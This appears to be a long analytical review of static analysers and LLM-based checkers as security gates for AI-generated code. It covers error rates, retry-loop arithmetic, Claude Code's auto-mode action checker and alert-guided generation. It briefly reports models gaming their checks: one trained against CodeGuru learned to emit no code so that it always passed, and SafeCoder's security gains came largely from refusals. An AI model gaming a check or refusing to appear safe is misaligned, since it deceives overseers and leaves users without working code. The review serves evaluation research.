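Firouzi and Ghafari also report precision and recall for the programs that both tools flagged. With the overlap known, it is possible to work out how many programs at least one tool flagged:

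| | Semgrep | CodeQL | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs flagged (of 421) | 227 | 143 | 126 | 244 |
| Safe programs flagged (of 659) | 210 | 70 | 40 | 240 |
| False-alarm rate | 32% | 11% | 6% | 36% |
| Miss rate | 46% | 66% | 70% | 42% |
| Precision | 52% | 67% | 76% | 50% |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches only 17 more vulnerable programs and raises 30 more false alarms. Together, the two tools still miss 177 of the 421 vulnerable programs.

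In the rebuilt counts, Semgrep leaves 60% of programs unflagged and CodeQL leaves 80%, which matches the paper. But the paper also reports that Semgrep agreed with the human labels on 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%, while the counts give 63% and 68%, which puts CodeQL ahead. Agreement is a poor measure here because a tool that never raised an alert would agree with the labels on 61% of programs.

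Both tools would have been weak gates. If a developer had thrown away every program that Semgrep flagged, 30% of the remaining programs would have been vulnerable, compared with 39% before the check. With CodeQL, the figure would have been 32%.

The effective sample is also smaller than 659 safe programs, because ten programs written for the same task will often use the same functions and trigger the same rules. If the programs were independent of each other, the interval for Semgrep's false-alarm rate would run from 28% to 36%. If all ten programs for a task always had the same result, there would in effect be only about 66 safe programs, and the interval would run from 22% to 44%. The right interval lies somewhere in between, depending on how often a model's second attempt at a task triggers the same alert as its first.

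CodeQL flagged 11% of the safe programs in this test and missed 66% of the unsafe ones. On the OWASP Benchmark, it flagged 68% of the safe programs and missed 3% of the unsafe ones. The OWASP programs are in Java rather than Python, and all the safe ones contain decoys. Applying the OWASP error rates to GPT-4o's Python would have greatly overestimated false alarms and underestimated misses.

### Why checking only the alerts isn't enough

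Labelling 1,080 programs takes a lot of work, and many researchers read only the code that their tools flag. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers from 2025 on secure code generation and found that four had no manual inspection. In some of the others, reviewers checked only what the tools had reported. Fu and colleagues had two reviewers inspect code already filtered as insecure, and Tony and colleagues went through the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL to discard the false ones.

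Reviewing only the programs a tool flags measures its precision but not its miss rate. If the reviewers had read only the 437 programs that Semgrep flagged, they would have found 227 vulnerable ones and calculated the same precision, 52%. If the other 643 programs were all safe, the miss rate would be 0% and the false-alarm rate 25%. If they were all vulnerable, the miss rate would be 74% and the false-alarm rate 100%.

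Checking a random sample of the unflagged programs narrows this range with a reasonable amount of work. If the reviewers had also read 100 of the 643 and found 30 vulnerable, they could have estimated about 193 misses, with an interval from 141 to 255. The miss rate would then lie between 38% and 53%. Sampling works less well when vulnerable programs are rare. If a sample of 100 contains none, the true share could still be about 3%, or 300 programs in a batch of 10,000 unflagged ones.

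The same problem affects attempts to reduce false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* used its 500 reviewed false alarms to write more precise versions of CodeQL's queries. The new queries removed over 80% of the reviewed false alarms, but only 16% of the false alarms from the same queries in the full dataset. They also lost one in eight of the known correct alerts, so reducing false alarms can mean missing more vulnerabilities. A review of alerts can't show how many vulnerabilities the original queries had missed.

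### What counts as unsafe

All these rates depend on the reviewers' labels. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task was designed to provoke. A program labelled safe might therefore contain some other flaw, and an alert on that flaw would look like a false alarm. Both tools often reported other weaknesses, and nobody checked whether those reports were correct.

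If 50 of Semgrep's 210 false alarms were correct alerts on other flaws, its false-alarm rate would fall from 32% to 26% and its precision would rise from 52% to 63%. Its miss rate might also rise, since some of the programs that drew no alert probably have other flaws. The 32% is best read as the share of programs without the target weakness that Semgrep flagged.

Reviewers often label programs for only one weakness. In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), two reviewers checked 141 programs that CodeQL couldn't assess, and they too considered only the weakness under investigation. When they checked whether code protected passwords properly, they ignored the strength of the hashing algorithm, so a program could count as safe even if it hashed passwords with an algorithm that attackers can break.

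Expert reviewers can understand flaws that no rule describes. In one of Firouzi and Ghafari's examples, GPT-4o wrote a check meant to allow redirects only to example.com. The check could still accept `https://example.com@evil.com`, which takes a browser to evil.com because the browser treats `example.com` as a user name. Neither the model's self-criticism nor the analysers caught this. After the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found and fixed the problem.

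The people who write a seeded benchmark put the flaws in themselves, so nobody has to judge each program. The labels are reliable for those flaws, but the programs may be unlike real code and may have been in a model's training data. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* that models could have been trained on SecurityEval, a set of 130 tasks taken from examples on the CWE website. Some of Firouzi and Ghafari's tasks come from SecurityEval, so GPT-4o may have done better on them than it would on new ones.

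A benchmark can also favour an analyser if its tasks resemble the analyser's rules. One SecurityEval task concerns programs that check a web address by searching for a trusted name inside it, and CodeQL has a rule for exactly this mistake. *CWEval* (2025) shows that the rule catches two insecure versions of the code, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one.

Security tests avoid this dependence on the form of the code because they run the program on hostile input and check what happens. They are usually combined with ordinary tests of whether the program does its job, since useless code is often secure. Dai and colleagues show a case in which a technique for making models write safer code left only the import lines and the function's name, which an analyser would not flag.

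Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code, to a 14-billion-parameter model. On a benchmark scored with CodeQL, the share of secure code rose from 40% to 98%. On CWEval's Python tasks, where code must both work and be secure, the score fell from 48% to 20%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and the second seems to have only about 25, since every score is a multiple of four points. Still, a fall from 12 tasks to five is hard to reconcile with almost perfect security. Liu and colleagues attribute much of SafeCoder's apparent security to the model refusing to answer.

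Security tests cover only the attacks somebody thought to include, so a program that passes may still be open to others. A working exploit is the most convincing evidence that a program is unsafe, but a failed exploit shows only that one attack failed. Both methods therefore label some unsafe programs safe. If an analyser correctly flags such a program, the alert counts as a false alarm, and if it misses the vulnerability, that counts as a correct result. Lunghi and colleagues, who used exploits on one benchmark and security tests on another, found alerts barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code. Some of the alerts they counted as false may have been correct alerts on unsafe programs labelled safe.

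The worst oracle for judging a tool is one that includes the tool's own results. Gong and colleagues, another of the teams in Firouzi and Ghafari's review, counted a program as vulnerable if a human reviewer, CodeQL or Bandit flagged it. This is a cautious way to score a model, but it can't be used to assess CodeQL or Bandit, because any program either tool flags counts as vulnerable and so can't be a false alarm.

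### CodeQL and CodeGuru on the same code

When an analyser serves as the oracle, the choice of analyser affects how insecure a model appears. Liu and colleagues ran CodeQL and CodeGuru on four models' answers to Meta's instruction prompts. The tools flagged these shares:

| Model | CodeQL | CodeGuru |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 3.7% |
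| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 5.9% |

CodeQL and CodeGuru rank the models in the same order, and three of the four pairs are close. But Qwen3-32B looks about as secure as o4-mini according to CodeQL and clearly less secure according to CodeGuru.

Although their totals were similar, the tools also differed greatly in what they found. CodeQL most often reported values that were assigned to a variable and never used (26 cases), which is usually untidy rather than dangerous. CodeGuru most often reported risky cryptography (51 cases), weak hashing (49) and operating-system command injection (46). CodeGuru reported 11 of the weaknesses on the 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous, and CodeQL reported four. Someone trying to improve one of these models would draw quite different conclusions from the two reports.

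The two examples Liu and colleagues print are weak support for their conclusion that CodeGuru is the better tool. In the first, o4-mini wrote a function to stop a program from running twice at once. CodeGuru warned that the function opens a file and may never close it, and the paper counts this alert as correct. But the function keeps the file open on purpose, because closing it would release the lock that blocks a second copy. The alert could be right only about the branch in which another copy is already running.

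In the second example, CodeGuru flagged the use of SHA-1, an outdated hashing algorithm, and CodeQL did not, which the paper counts as a miss by CodeQL. But the prompt explicitly required SHA-1, so every correct answer would have triggered the alert. The alert could be a task-bound false alarm or a sensible warning about an unwise request, depending on what the hash is for, which the prompt doesn't specify. Similarly, Dai and colleagues fault CodeQL for missing a program that runs a shell script supplied by the user, although the task was to run that script.

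CodeGuru also misses many vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues ran it on 8,005 pieces of Python code from a database of known vulnerabilities, each taken from just before the fix, and it confirmed a vulnerability in only 1,934, or 24%. This is a rough estimate of recall, because some flaws can't be seen without the rest of the project, and an alert may concern something other than the recorded flaw. The team then used the confirmed cases to write training prompts and rewarded its model when CodeGuru found nothing wrong with the answer. At first the model learned to give answers with no code, which always passed, so the team changed the reward to require some code.

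## When blocked code is written again: Claude Code's auto mode and the case for tolerating false alarms

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many eventually stopped paying close attention. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to an automatic check, which lets a command run or blocks it.

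The checker is a language model that reads the proposed command together with the user's messages. Unlike Semgrep or CodeQL, it isn't rule-based, and it judges an agent's actions rather than finished programs. But it can block a command before it runs, and another model has to deal with any false alarm.

The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. This stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions, and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reviews it in the second, reasoning at length before it decides. With both stages, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.4% and the miss rate rises to 17%. The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 actions. The 17% figure represents nine misses, and its 95%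 Wilson interval runs from 9% to 30%.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user, and if there is no user to ask, the process ends. Anthropic argues that this rule makes false alarms tolerable, because each one "costs a single retry". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for most individual and team plans from August, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps. The announcement also reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

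The argument about retries also applies to generated code. False alarms can't erode a model's trust in the checker, as they could with Coverity's customers, and rewriting the program takes little computing time. If a new draft costs 10 cents, compared with $25 for a quarter of an hour of a developer's time, the single-decision rule lowers the threshold for the badly formatted log message from 83% to 2%. That seems to justify very strict checks, but the rule doesn't account for what the model writes on the next attempt or whether the gate will judge it more accurately.

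### The arithmetic of a retry loop

In the simplest retry loop, a gate checks each draft a model writes, and the model keeps writing new drafts until one passes. Assume for now that the drafts are independent, each unsafe with probability *v*, and that the gate's error rates *a* and *m* stay the same from draft to draft.

A draft can pass in two ways. It can be safe and raise no false alarm, with probability (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*), or it can be unsafe and go undetected, with probability *vm*. The probability that a draft passes is therefore

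*A* = (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*) + *vm*

The loop always needs one draft, and with probability 1 − *A* it starts again from the same position. If *E* is the expected number of drafts, then *E* = 1 + (1 − *A*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*A*. Misses contribute *vm* to *A*, so the unsafe share of accepted code is *vm*/*A*.

Here are the results for *v* = 0.39, with the rates worked out earlier from the 1,080 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari checked by hand, and for an imaginary checker that is much stricter:

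| Gate | *a* | *m* | Expected drafts | Unsafe share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.25 | 32% |
| Semgrep | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 30% |
| Strict checker (hypothetical) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 11% |

The strict checker blocks half of all safe programs, a rate that human readers would not tolerate. On average, the loop writes 2.9 drafts for each one it accepts. The checker wrongly blocks about 0.9 safe drafts and correctly blocks about 1.0 unsafe ones. If each draft costs 10 cents, the false alarms add 9 cents to the cost of an accepted program. The checker reduces the share of accepted programs that are unsafe from 39% to 11%.

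CodeQL and Semgrep achieve far less. Their unsafe shares, 32% and 30%, are the same as if the developer threw away every flagged program without retrying. Retrying replaces the discarded programs with others of the same quality, so the developer ends up with more programs but not safer ones.

Drafts also vary in how much computation they take. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a paper on how to spread attempts over many tasks, reports that in every workload tested, wrong answers were longer than correct ones and tasks with low pass rates led to longer answers. The expected number of drafts therefore probably understates the computation needed for retries where they are most common.

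### How much a pass is worth

The effect of a gate is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a draft is unsafe are *v* to 1 − *v*. Among drafts that pass, they are *vm* to (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*). Passing the gate therefore multiplies the odds by

*m* / (1 − *a*)

This factor is 0.74 for CodeQL, 0.68 for Semgrep and 0.2 for the strict checker. Since 39% of drafts are unsafe, the odds that a draft is unsafe start at 0.64. Multiplying by the strict checker's factor reduces them to 0.13, a probability of 11%.

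False alarms enter this factor only through 1 − *a*, so more of them make the factor larger. Suppose the strict checker's false-alarm rate rises from 50% to 80% while it still misses 10% of unsafe drafts. The factor rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the unsafe share of accepted code rises from 11% to 24%, even though the loop needs 6.2 drafts instead of 2.9. The extra alarms remove only safe drafts, so unsafe ones make up a larger share of those accepted.

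A higher false-alarm rate is worth accepting only if it reduces misses enough. If a stricter setting raises the false-alarm rate from *a*₁ to *a*₂, accepted code becomes safer only if the miss rate falls from *m*₁ to below *m*₁(1 − *a*₂)/(1 − *a*₁). A team that starts from CodeQL's rates and is willing to block half of all safe drafts would have to cut the miss rate from 66% to below 37%. Semgrep, with a false-alarm rate of 32%, had to miss fewer than 50% of unsafe programs to do better than CodeQL. It missed 46%, so it did slightly better.

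At the other extreme, a gate that blocks drafts at random has a miss rate of 1 − *a*. The factor is then 1, and a pass is no evidence that a draft is safe. Some real analysers come close to this. Lunghi and colleagues report that between 62% and 87% of working programs failed at least one security test, and that the analysers flagged only about 5% of those. Even with no false alarms, a retry loop would have reduced an unsafe share of 62% only to 61%.

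Auto mode's first stage alone has a factor of 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the full check. If retries were unlimited and had no drawbacks, Anthropic would get safer behaviour by leaving out the second stage. But auto mode limits the number of blocks, so a false alarm does more harm than forcing a single retry. In a session where 200 harmless actions reach the checker, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% means 17 blocks on average and roughly a one in four chance of reaching 20, which would interrupt the user. At 0.4%, the average is less than one.

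### Making the gate stricter

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same formulas for repeated sampling in *ROC-n-reroll*. They study a checker that scores each answer and accepts those above a threshold. The average number of attempts is 1/*A* and the accuracy of accepted answers is 1 − *vm*/*A*, though they use different symbols. They also examine what happens as the threshold rises.

The answer is easier to follow on a graph with the share of unsafe drafts that pass (*m*) along the bottom and the share of safe drafts that pass (1 − *a*) up the side. Each threshold gives one point, and the points form a ROC curve. A gate that passes everything sits at the top right, and one that blocks everything sits at the origin, in the bottom left. A straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has a slope of (1 − *a*)/*m*, and a pass divides the odds that the code is unsafe by that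 number. Raising the threshold moves the point towards the origin, and accepted code gets safer as long as the line gets steeper.

If the curve bends like an arch throughout, a stricter threshold never makes accepted code less safe, but the improvement can eventually stop. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a curve that leaves the origin smoothly, the slope there limits the accuracy of accepted answers. The strict checker in the table passes 50% of safe drafts and 10% of unsafe ones. If the curve is straight between the origin and that point, its slope along that stretch is 5. A threshold that passes 10% of safe drafts and 2% of unsafe ones would then still leave 11% of accepted code unsafe, but the loop would need 14.5 drafts for each program instead of 2.9.

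They also show that results at a lenient threshold barely predict results at a strict one, because the two depend on opposite ends of the curve. In one experiment, a small language model answered school mathematics problems and two larger models scored the answers. The loop was equally accurate with either checker when it used few attempts, but one checker gave clearly higher accuracy as the number of attempts grew. A team that plans to run a strict gate therefore has to measure the gate's error rates at that setting.

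Rule-based analysers offer only a few points on such a curve, and the curve may not have a helpful shape. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures provide four points. Blocking a program only when both CodeQL and Semgrep flag it leaves 32% of accepted code unsafe and requires 1.2 drafts. Blocking it when either tool flags it leaves 30% unsafe and requires 1.8 drafts. Using CodeQL or Semgrep alone gives results between these two. A stricter gate therefore requires more drafts but changes the unsafe share of accepted code by only two or three percentage points.

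When drafts take little compute, a model can also write several and keep the one with the best score. Dorner and colleagues compare this with stopping at the first draft that passes a threshold. For the same average number of drafts, the threshold method is at least as accurate if the curve is arch-shaped.

### When the number of drafts is limited

Real loops give up after a while. If a loop allows at most *N* drafts, the chance that any of them passes is 1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*. Of the programs that the loop does accept, the same share as before is unsafe. For *v* = 0.39, the outcomes for each task are as follows, with rounding:

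| Gate | Drafts allowed | Safe code | Unsafe code | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| CodeQL | 1 | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| CodeQL | 5 | 68% | 32% | under 1% |
| Semgrep | 1 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Semgrep | 5 | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Strict checker | 1 | 31% | 4% | 66% |
| Strict checker | 5 | 78% | 10% | 12% |

When the model gets only one draft, the strict checker halves the number of tasks that end in safe code. It needs three drafts to do better than no gate, and four to do better than CodeQL. How strict a gate should be therefore depends on how many drafts the model gets.

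Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same pattern in real software work. An agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source projects, and a language model estimated how likely each attempt was to be correct. When the agent had only one attempt per problem, blocking attempts that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses a threshold from a small labelled sample, used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more. The check assessed correctness rather than security, but the same calculation applies to security checks.

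A designer also has to decide what happens when the checker rejects every draft. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairings of a model that solves problems with a model that checks the solutions, and its loop kept the tenth answer if the checker had rejected all ten. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy but risky for a security gate, because more than half of the drafts that the strict checker blocks are unsafe. If a loop with five drafts released the last one even when the checker had blocked all five, 16% of tasks would end in unsafe code instead of 10%.

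Unused drafts can go to other tasks. Iyengar simulated a shared pool of drafts for a set of programming problems. Once a draft passed, that problem's unused drafts went to the problems still unsolved. This raised the share of problems solved by about half a percentage point over a fixed number of drafts per problem. The tests used as the gate rarely accepted a wrong program, so extra attempts did little harm. If the gate often missed bad programs, most of the drafts under the same policy would go to the tasks where a pass is least trustworthy.

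### Task-bound false alarms

All of this assumes that false alarms are independent from one draft to the next. If a gate blocks 30% of safe drafts at random, the probability that it blocks five in a row is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so retrying makes false alarms almost irrelevant. But a gate that blocks every safe draft on 30% of tasks and none on the rest also has an average rate of 30%. Writing the server that has to accept connections on all network addresses is one of the blocked tasks. The gate would block all five safe drafts, and more retries would not help.

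The loop does not necessarily stop there, because the gate can still miss unsafe drafts. Suppose that 30% of drafts are unsafe and the gate misses 20% of those. Each draft then has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% chance of being unsafe and getting through, while no safe draft can pass. With a limit of five drafts, 1 − 0.94⁵ = 27% of such tasks end in unsafe code and the other 73% end with no code. Allowing more drafts raises the unsafe share. With no limit, all of these tasks would eventually end in unsafe code, after about 17 drafts on average.

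The next table compares the two ways of reaching an average false-alarm rate of 30%, again with *v* = 0.3, *m* = 0.2 and up to five drafts:

| Where the false alarms fall | Safe code | Unsafe code | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 30% of the safe drafts for every task | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| On every safe draft for 30% of the tasks | 64% | 14% | 22% |

Of the programs accepted, 11% are unsafe with the first gate and 17% with the second, and the second gate also leaves more than a fifth of tasks unfinished. An evaluation that reported only *a* and *m* would not show these differences.

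The 27% may be too high for some tasks. An unsafe draft that does what the task requires will usually contain the flagged construct too, so the gate would block it along with the safe ones. Drafts that leave out the requirement are the most likely to pass. For example, a server that accepts connections only from its own machine would clear the alert, but nobody on another machine could use it. The loop will accept that draft unless it also tests whether the program works.

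Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, note that a checker might reject every correct solution to a problem, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It now clearly does happen with checkers that language models write. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a fault in a software project. For each task, the models had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. They then ran these checkers on 4,993 hidden test cases.

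The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. If the false alarms were independent, such a checker would reject five valid solutions in a row about 0.4% of the time. But when Yin and colleagues had the same model write four more sets of 222 checkers, between 68 and 75 in each set rejected every solution, valid or not. These checkers accounted for more than 93% of the false alarms. In the records of nine models, checkers that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of the false alarms.

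The causes were often small. In one task, a customer wanted to change an order that included three items of office equipment. The checker identified them with a keyword list that left out headphones, so it counted two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another checker's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query, and that checker also rejected all nine valid solutions. The models had tested their checkers, but sometimes only on solutions that didn't trigger the faulty condition, and sometimes no valid solution had ever passed.

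These programs check whether an agent has completed a task, and a security analyser with rules that experts have refined over years may behave differently. The checkers that rejected everything also let no bad solutions through, so a rewriting loop that depended on one would produce no accepted code rather than unsafe code. Firouzi and Ghafari's data include ten programs for each task, so they could show how much the false alarms from CodeQL and Semgrep cluster on particular tasks, but the published rates pool all the tasks. Without separate rates for each task, the figure of 1.7 drafts for Semgrep is best read as an average that may include many tasks needing one draft and some that no number of drafts would complete.

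Yin and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they did not test: confirm that a checker accepts a correct solution, and then that it accepts other solutions the task permits. For a security gate, this means running a few programs known to be safe through the gate before the loop starts. If the gate blocks all of them for the same reason, writing more drafts will not help.

### Tasks where the gate sees nothing

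Misses can cluster by task as well. *SecDrift* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in generated code, included six types of weakness for which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had flagged any program. Reviewers read 15 programs of each type. They found a vulnerability in 14 of the 15 that concerned cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run a script in another visitor's browser, and in 7 of the 15 that concerned weak cryptography. All 30 programs that concerned certificate checks or passwords written into the code were safe.

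On a task like the cross-site scripting ones, the first draft always passes, safe or not, so the gate has no effect on the result. However, clustered misses don't necessarily make accepted code worse on average. Suppose CodeQL's 66% miss rate meant it missed every unsafe draft on 66% of tasks and none on the others. With the other figures unchanged, 28% of accepted code would be unsafe, slightly less than the 32% for independent misses, because the loop would remove every unsafe draft on a third of the tasks. All the remaining unsafe code would be in the other two-thirds, and a team working only on that kind of task would get no protection.

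### Why later drafts are less trustworthy

Some tasks are also much harder for models than others. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from one benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

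Stroebl and colleagues studied programming tasks in which a set of unit tests decided which programs were accepted and a much larger set of tests showed which were correct. A wrong program that passes the unit tests is a miss, and they assume no false alarms. Having the model write more drafts can't lower the miss rate, which therefore limits how accurate the accepted programs can be.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs accepted after many attempts were more often wrong. The language model has no memory of its earlier drafts, but easy tasks tend to pass early, so later drafts are mostly for hard tasks. The researchers fitted a simple model to one of their cases, Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy and the language model gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests miss a quarter of wrong programs. As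 a result, 16% of the programs that pass on the first draft are wrong. This rises to 42% on the second draft and 58% on the third, when nearly all the remaining tasks are hard.

The best number of drafts therefore depends on how much harm a miss does, even if drafts are free. With the same figures, it is best to stop after two drafts if releasing a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one if it does twice as much. In experiments with four models, Stroebl and colleagues found that five attempts or fewer were best when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. They note that the harm could be much greater in security, where attackers may be able to exploit a bug.

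The ceiling also depends on the model that writes the code. In Stroebl and colleagues' results, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. Semgrep's factor of 0.68, applied to the odds, reduces an unsafe share of 39% to 30%. A better model that writes unsafe code 25% of the time produces a smaller unsafe share on its first draft, without a gate.

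But a gate can miss a larger share of wrong programs when the model improves. Iyengar calculated that the share of a model's wrong programs that passed a fixed set of unit tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early, fairly weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but those they do make are harder to detect. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models' accepted programs are more often wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 80% of programs wrong and the tests miss 10% of those, while a strong one gets 10% wrong and the tests miss 31%. Then 29% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. If security flaws follow the same pattern, the miss rates that Firouzi and Ghafari measured on GPT-4o's code are too low for the models that have replaced it, and a team would need to measure them again with each new model.

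### Blocks as evidence

A run of blocks makes it more likely that a task has a task-bound false alarm. Suppose that 5% of tasks have one and that on the others the gate blocks safe drafts independently, with *v* = 0.3, *m* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3 as before. The gate blocks an ordinary draft 45% of the time, so five blocks in a row happen on 1.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 73% of task-bound ones. About two-thirds of tasks with five blocks in a row are therefore task-bound, compared with 5% of all tasks. If a sixth draft then passes, it has a 27% chance of being unsafe, compared with 11% for a draft that passes first time.

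Another reason to limit retries is that repeated blocks are unlikely to happen by chance. In auto mode, the probability that the full check blocks three harmless actions in a row by chance is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row more likely mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the user's request calls for an action the checker will not allow. A fourth attempt is unlikely to resolve either problem, but the user can say which one it is.

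## Feeding alerts back to the model: a 2026 experiment on three benchmarks

The retry-loop formulas treat every draft as a fresh attempt, but most real loops also pass the analyser's alerts to the model. A correct alert should reduce the number of drafts needed, because it identifies what to change. A false one may lead the model to change code that was fine. In November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues reported an experiment that measured both effects. They gave alerts to three models while the models were writing Python, and evaluated the finished programs without using the analysers.

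### Stopping at the flagged line

Earlier systems let the model finish a program before analysing it. Lunghi and colleagues interrupt it. Their software runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line, as long as the code so far is valid Python. Suppose a model is writing a program that reads XML files from strangers, and begins like this:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET
```

Semgrep raises an alert because an attacker can exploit Python's standard XML parser, for example with a tiny file that expands until it fills memory. The software stops the model, deletes the line and passes the alert to the model.

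It can do this in two ways. One, called Comment, requires the model to introduce each block of code with a comment such as "We will now parse the file". After an alert, the software goes back to the last of these comments and adds another that begins "I will avoid this issue" and contains Semgrep's message. The model then continues from there as though it had written the added comment itself.

Steering adds the alert to the user's request, along with a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any recommendation that contradicts the task. If the same alert recurs, the model starts the program from the beginning, because models tend to keep using a library once they have imported it. After five rollbacks, the software switches Semgrep off and lets the model finish. Every task therefore ends with a program, even if the alert is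 unresolved.

Lunghi and colleagues compared both methods with a single unguided draft and with three older methods, which revise whole programs for up to five rounds:

- **Self-Refine** uses no analyser. The model criticises its own program and rewrites it until it has no more criticisms, which shows how much revision helps by itself.
- **FDSP**, from *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), gives the model a Bandit report. The model explains the report, proposes several fixes and works on each until Bandit raises no alert. Lunghi and colleagues also ran a version with Semgrep.
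- **PromSec** never shows the model the report. A neural network alters a graph of the program, and a language model writes code to match the altered graph. Bandit's alerts serve only as a score and a signal to stop.

The experiment tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The Qwen models, which date from 2024, are weak by current standards, but the DeepSeek model is not. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), it scored 72% on a set of repository tasks, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 75%.

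### The benchmarks and their oracles

Lunghi and colleagues chose three benchmarks because alerts relate to the tasks differently in each:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Alerts on the answers | Security oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Rare | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 | The most common one contradicts the task | Exploits against the running server |
| RiskyPy | 73 | Very common | A language model as judge |

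RiskyPy should suit alert-based guidance best because it includes only tasks that a small model could solve and for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution.

It also has the least reliable oracle, a GPT-5.1 judge. To check the judge, two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure, and they agreed on only 33. One considered 30 of them secure, the other 17. The judge agreed with the two engineers on 74% and 72% of the programs, more often than they agreed with each other, and it matched 28 of the 33 labels they shared. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed far more often, but they were looking for one named weakness in each program, whereas these engineers had to decide whether anything in the program was exploitable. A stricter judge would have given lower security scores throughout.

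### How much an alert reveals

Alerts can only help with weaknesses that the analyser detects. On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, so even a model that repaired every flagged weakness would have left more than 94% of those programs insecure.

Alerts were more frequent on BaxBench, but they gave DeepSeek almost no information about which of its servers were exploitable. Exploits succeeded against 39% of its flagged servers and 41% of all its working servers.

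RiskyPy looks better at first, because the analysers flagged between 80% and 94% of the insecure programs. But they also flagged most of the secure ones. These are the counts for DeepSeek's working programs over three runs, worked out from the published percentages:

| | Insecure | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 16 |

Precision is 90 / 189, or 47.6%, barely above the base rate of 45.5%. The false-alarm rate is 99 / 115, or 86%, compared with about 70% for the two Qwen models.

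The absence of an alert was more informative, since only six of the 22 unflagged programs (27%) were insecure. A gate could reject every flagged draft, but it would need nearly ten drafts for each one it accepted, even if alerts were spread randomly across drafts. Alerts probably aren't random, because the designers picked tasks whose solutions draw them, and on some tasks every reasonable draft may be flagged. Because of this selection, 86% is also a poor guide to the false-alarm rate on ordinary code.

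### What guidance gained and what it broke

Lunghi and colleagues' main measure is the share of tasks that end in a program that is both secure and working. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Steering raised it from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share of programs that worked at all fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. The full results for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, with output tokens as a multiple of what an unguided draft uses, were:

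| Method | Secure and working | Working but insecure | Not working | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 43.8% | 3.7% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 45.7% | 35.6% | 18.7% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 61.6% | 10.1% | 28.3% | 8.5 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 26.0% | 10.5% | 18.3 |
| PromSec | 44.7% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 24.1 |

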